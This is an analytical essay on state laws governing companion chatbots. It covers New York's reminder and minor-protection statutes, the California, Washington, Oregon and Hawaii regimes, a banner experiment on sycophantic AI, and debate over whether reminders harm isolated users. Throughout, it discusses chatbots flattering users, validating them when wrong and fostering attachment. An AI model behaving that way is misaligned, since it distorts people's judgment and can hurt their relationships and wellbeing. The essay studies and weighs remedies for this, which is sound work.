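Suppose a woman of 30 talks to her companion chatbot for 45 minutes every evening and knows that it is software. In New York, she sees a notice every day but never the three-hour reminder. In California, she may see only the notice about minors. A boy of 15 who talks for four hours gets two notices in New York. In California, he gets a disclosure and one break reminder if the provider knows his age. Otherwise, he gets the same treatment as the woman.

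New York's penalty is also easier to impose, because the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone was injured. A Californian who never got a break reminder would have to show that not getting it harmed him, a causation problem much like the one in the medical cases.

Three other states combine these elements differently.

| State | Who must get a notice | What it must convey | When | Enforcement |
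|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Known minors; adults only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | It is artificial; for minors, also a reminder to take a break | Every three hours for minors; no set time for adults | Injured users; $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
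| Washington | All users | It is artificial and not human | At the start and every three hours; every hour for minors | State consumer protection act, including suits by users |
| Oregon | Users whom the provider knows or has reason to believe are minors; adults as in California | The output is artificial; for minors, also a reminder to take a break | Every three hours for minors; no set time for adults | Injured users; $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
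| Hawaii | Users whom the provider knows or is reasonably certain are minors; adults as in California | It is AI and not human | For minors, a permanent label, or notices at the start and every hour with a break reminder | The state, under its law on deceptive practices; no private suits |

The rows for Washington, Oregon and Hawaii follow the text of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026). In California, Oregon and Hawaii, providers must tell adults they are communicating with an AI only if users could mistake the chatbot for a person, although Tobey and colleagues write that all twelve laws require providers to tell users this.

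The Rhode Island General Assembly's *S 2195 Substitute A* (2026) describes a duty much like New York's, with a notice at the start of a session and at least every three hours. The official explanation attached to the bill refers instead to a notice that the companion "does not have human emotions". That would arguably be the more useful message, since someone who knows she is talking to software may still feel that it cares about her.

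Colorado's law applies to conversational AI generally. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), providers must estimate users' ages and tell minors that they are interacting with AI, whether permanently, repeatedly or in response to something they write, and may not present the output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. Tobey and colleagues report that Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also require an AI disclosure. Connecticut also forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

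All twelve states require providers to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. As with medical answers, providers can make this referral without disclosing that the chatbot itself may respond badly.

None of the five statutes in the table requires a provider to disclose that its companion tends to agree with users. Washington's law would have covered Wan, who lived in Seattle, if it had been in force and ChatGPT had counted as a companion. It would have required ChatGPT to remind her every three hours that it was not human, which she presumably knew, but not to warn her that it might endorse her plans because she liked them. The law does restrict excessive praise that fosters emotional attachment, but only for minors.

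### New York's restrictions on features for minors

New York's second law uses restrictions instead of notices. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on October 28, 2026, and said that too many tragic incidents should have been stopped (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the state Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited the death of Adam Raine.

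From January 1, 2027, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits providers from offering minors twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Among them are:

- outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels emotions;
- outputs that imply a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- encouragement to keep conversations secret or not to seek help from suitable adults;
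- use of what the minor said about her health or personal life more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. The law contains no exception for providers that disclose the feature, so flattering a child would be unlawful even if the provider displayed a banner admitting that its chatbot flatters people.

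This law covers far more products than New York's 2025 law. Its definition of a "covered AI companion" includes any generative AI that converses in ordinary language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, as ChatGPT does. The exceptions for customer service and for research or technical help apply only if the system cannot respond on other topics.

The restrictions also affect adults, because a provider may offer the restricted features only after using an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. It cannot simply accept a user's statement that she is an adult. As Brinsa (2026) puts it in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, everyone in effect gets the child's version until they pass an age check. Hawaii's legislature had tried to avoid forcing companies to collect identity documents. New York partly addresses that concern by requiring at least one method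 that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider.

The rule on memory could make some advice worse. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may have to answer without taking the allergy into account. The same problem would arise if a teenager mentioned on Monday that she takes lithium and asked about ibuprofen on Wednesday.

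"Flattery or sycophancy" is also hard to define. The Forum asks whether a chatbot that tells a child it is proud of her for sharing something is encouraging her or flattering her. The definition covers outputs "at any point" in a conversation, so a provider could worry that a single sentence would break the law. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, argues that the law could lead companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools and that its vagueness raises First Amendment problems. California chose a more procedural approach in September. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California developers must evaluate the dangers a model poses to children and explain what they did to remove them, and that an independent auditor must review them.

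### An experiment with sycophancy labels

A ban that many companies consider vague would be hard to justify if a label worked just as well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people recruited online. Each participant spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a dispute they had been in, for example over excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified.

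Participants in three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation:

- the basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human";
- the sycophancy banner told them that the chatbot was AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the impact banner added that this has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how right they thought they had been, and said whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table gives differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations.

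| Banner | Moral trust | Perceived objectivity | Likelihood of returning | Belief that they were right | Intent to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Sycophancy | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Impact | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The basic banner, which is close to what the state laws require, had no statistically significant effect on any measure. Both explicit banners caused small but statistically significant drops in trust, perceived objectivity and people's stated likelihood of returning. The largest change was in moral trust, where a random person who saw the sycophancy banner would report less trust than a random person without a banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the banner had no effect. None of the changes in the last two columns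 was statistically significant. People also felt just as understood, validated and cared for with the banners as without them.

The null result for the basic banner is unsurprising, because participants presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot. It is more relevant to New York and Washington, where providers must repeat the notice to people who already know, than to California, whose rule for adults addresses people who mistake the chatbot for a person. The result doesn't show how the notice would affect someone who had made that mistake.

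The evidence on the explicit banners is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided to treat a benefit as ruled out only if the margin of error excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For belief in being right, the margins allow improvements of up to 0.19 for the sycophancy banner and 0.20 for the impact banner, so a modest benefit is possible. The evidence on intent to repair is firmer. The impact banner is unlikely to have raised intent by more than 0.09, although the sycophancy banner could have raised it by as much as 0.17.

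### Why a warning about persuasion did better

When Orchinik and Rand warned people that a chatbot might try to persuade them, attitude change fell by about half, and trust did not fall significantly. The sycophancy banners lowered trust but did not reliably change people's judgments. The two experiments provide some evidence for choosing among several possible explanations for this difference.

Participants may not have paid attention to the banners, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants read their warning before the conversation. At least some people must have read the explicit banners, since their opinion of the chatbot fell, but they may have stopped noticing the banners once they were absorbed in their own story.

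The subject could also matter, because a quarrel with a friend is more personal than housing policy. But Ibrahim and colleagues cite another study in which labels failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions. If that result holds up, the direction of the advice seems to matter more than the subject. The persuasion chatbot mostly argued against people's views, whereas this one took their side.

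A person who ignores a chatbot's argument about housing returns to her earlier opinion, while one who ignores its praise after a quarrel with a friend returns to her own account, in which she probably already saw herself as mostly right. Neither she nor the chatbot has heard the friend's side. A banner telling her to ask what the friend would say might be more useful, but nobody in this experiment saw one.

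Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works partly through feelings, while a label appeals to deliberate judgment. This fits their finding that people felt just as validated when they saw the explicit banners, and earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people accept a general warning but assume it applies to others, and that a label may give people a false sense of understanding the system. The last idea has the least support in their results, because it implies that people would rely more on the advice, and they found no clear increase.

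Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers reported their results. Orchinik and Rand's 48% was a difference of only about two points out of 100. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be 0.08 standard deviations, about the same as the statistically insignificant change in people's belief that they were right. Ibrahim and colleagues cannot calculate a comparable percentage, because every participant talked to a sycophantic chatbot and nobody rated their own conduct beforehand. If the conversation raised people's sense of being right by 0.2 standard deviations, a banner that removed half of the effect would have lowered it by 0.1, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

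The two findings may therefore conflict less than they seem to. But a provider that wanted people to apologise would find nothing encouraging in the repair results, and all of this comes from one short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a companion can agree with its user for months. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the model, for example so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before it validates anyone. That would also help people who don't read banners, and it is roughly what S9051B requires for minors.

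### Whether reminders can hurt isolated users

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users that a chatbot is not human could be harmful as well as ineffective. UW-Milwaukee summarises the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The argument starts from research showing that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know their companion is not human. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or tell the whole school.

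Because confiding in someone tends to increase closeness, Laestadius and Campos-Castillo infer that a reminder could strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. They also point to people who get comfort from a chatbot but are saddened by knowing it isn't a person. Reminding someone who feels that nobody else supports her could make her feel more alone. They warn that in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

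The first part of this argument rests on observations of users, but the harm from reminders is a prediction. No experiment cited in the summary compared isolated users who got reminders with similar users who did not, and Laestadius calls for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. The banner experiment does not settle whether reminders cause harm either. People who saw "This chatbot is AI, not human" felt as cared for as others and were about as likely to return, but they had only just started using the chatbot, and the researchers did not measure loneliness or distress. A serious harm to 1 user in 10,000 would almost certainly not appear in a group of about 650.

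The argument is stronger against reminders on a fixed schedule than against disclosure in general. New York's section 1702 requires the three-hour notice even when a user is in severe distress. A provider that paused the notice on a psychologist's advice would break the law. Lawmakers could allow a short delay during a crisis referral, although a provider might then be tempted to classify too many conversations as crises.

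### Lawmakers' reasons for requiring reminders

Washington's legislature accepted that companion chatbots can offer accessible emotional support. It required "clear and ongoing disclosure" because chatbots can imitate empathy and affection, and because minors in particular may lose sight of the difference between a person and a machine. Hawaii's legislature was also concerned that minors might believe they were talking to a human or a sentient being. These reasons concern people whom a chatbot could deceive. Research on adults who know what they are using does little to undermine them, because a notice that is useless to those adults might still help a child.

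New York has a different purpose for its reminders, which the governor's announcement, reposted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists under the heading "Interrupt extended use". WSHU (2025) reports Hochul's view that companies should have to help limit exploitation by products that keep users engaged. An interruption might work even if the user learns nothing from it. The banner experiment did not test this, because the banner stayed on the screen and did not interrupt users. But New York's notice only has to state that the user is not communicating with a human, whereas California, Oregon and one of Hawaii's two options add a reminder for minors to take a break. If the purpose is to end a long session, the reminder to take a break seems better, and New York could test both.

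Reminders are also cheap, and a regulator can check them by opening the app and waiting, whereas it is much harder to determine whether a chatbot flattered a child. When New York's legislature restricted features for minors in S9051B, it expressly left the 2025 law and its reminders in place. From January, minors in New York will therefore have both the reminders and the feature restrictions. Adults who pass the age check will get the reminders, but chatbots will still be allowed to flatter them.
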